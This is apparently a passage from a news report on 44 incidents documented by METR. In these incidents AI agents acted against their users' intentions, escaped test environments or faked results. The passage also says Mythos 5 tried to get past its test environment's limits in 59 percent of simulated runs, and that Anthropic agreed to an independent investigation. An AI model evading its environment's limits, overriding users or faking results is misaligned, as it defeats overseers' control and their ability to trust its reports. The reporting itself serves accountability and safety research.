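The settings were also unusual. In all of these incidents, the models had instructions to break into something and ran without some of their normal safeguards, and many of the tasks were impossible. The rates of misconduct are therefore weak evidence about everyday use. Related behavior appeared in Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software work, where Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But those tasks also could not be finished without testing those limits.

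The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Access to training records would let investigators check whether milder versions of the same conduct had earned reward before the serious versions appeared.
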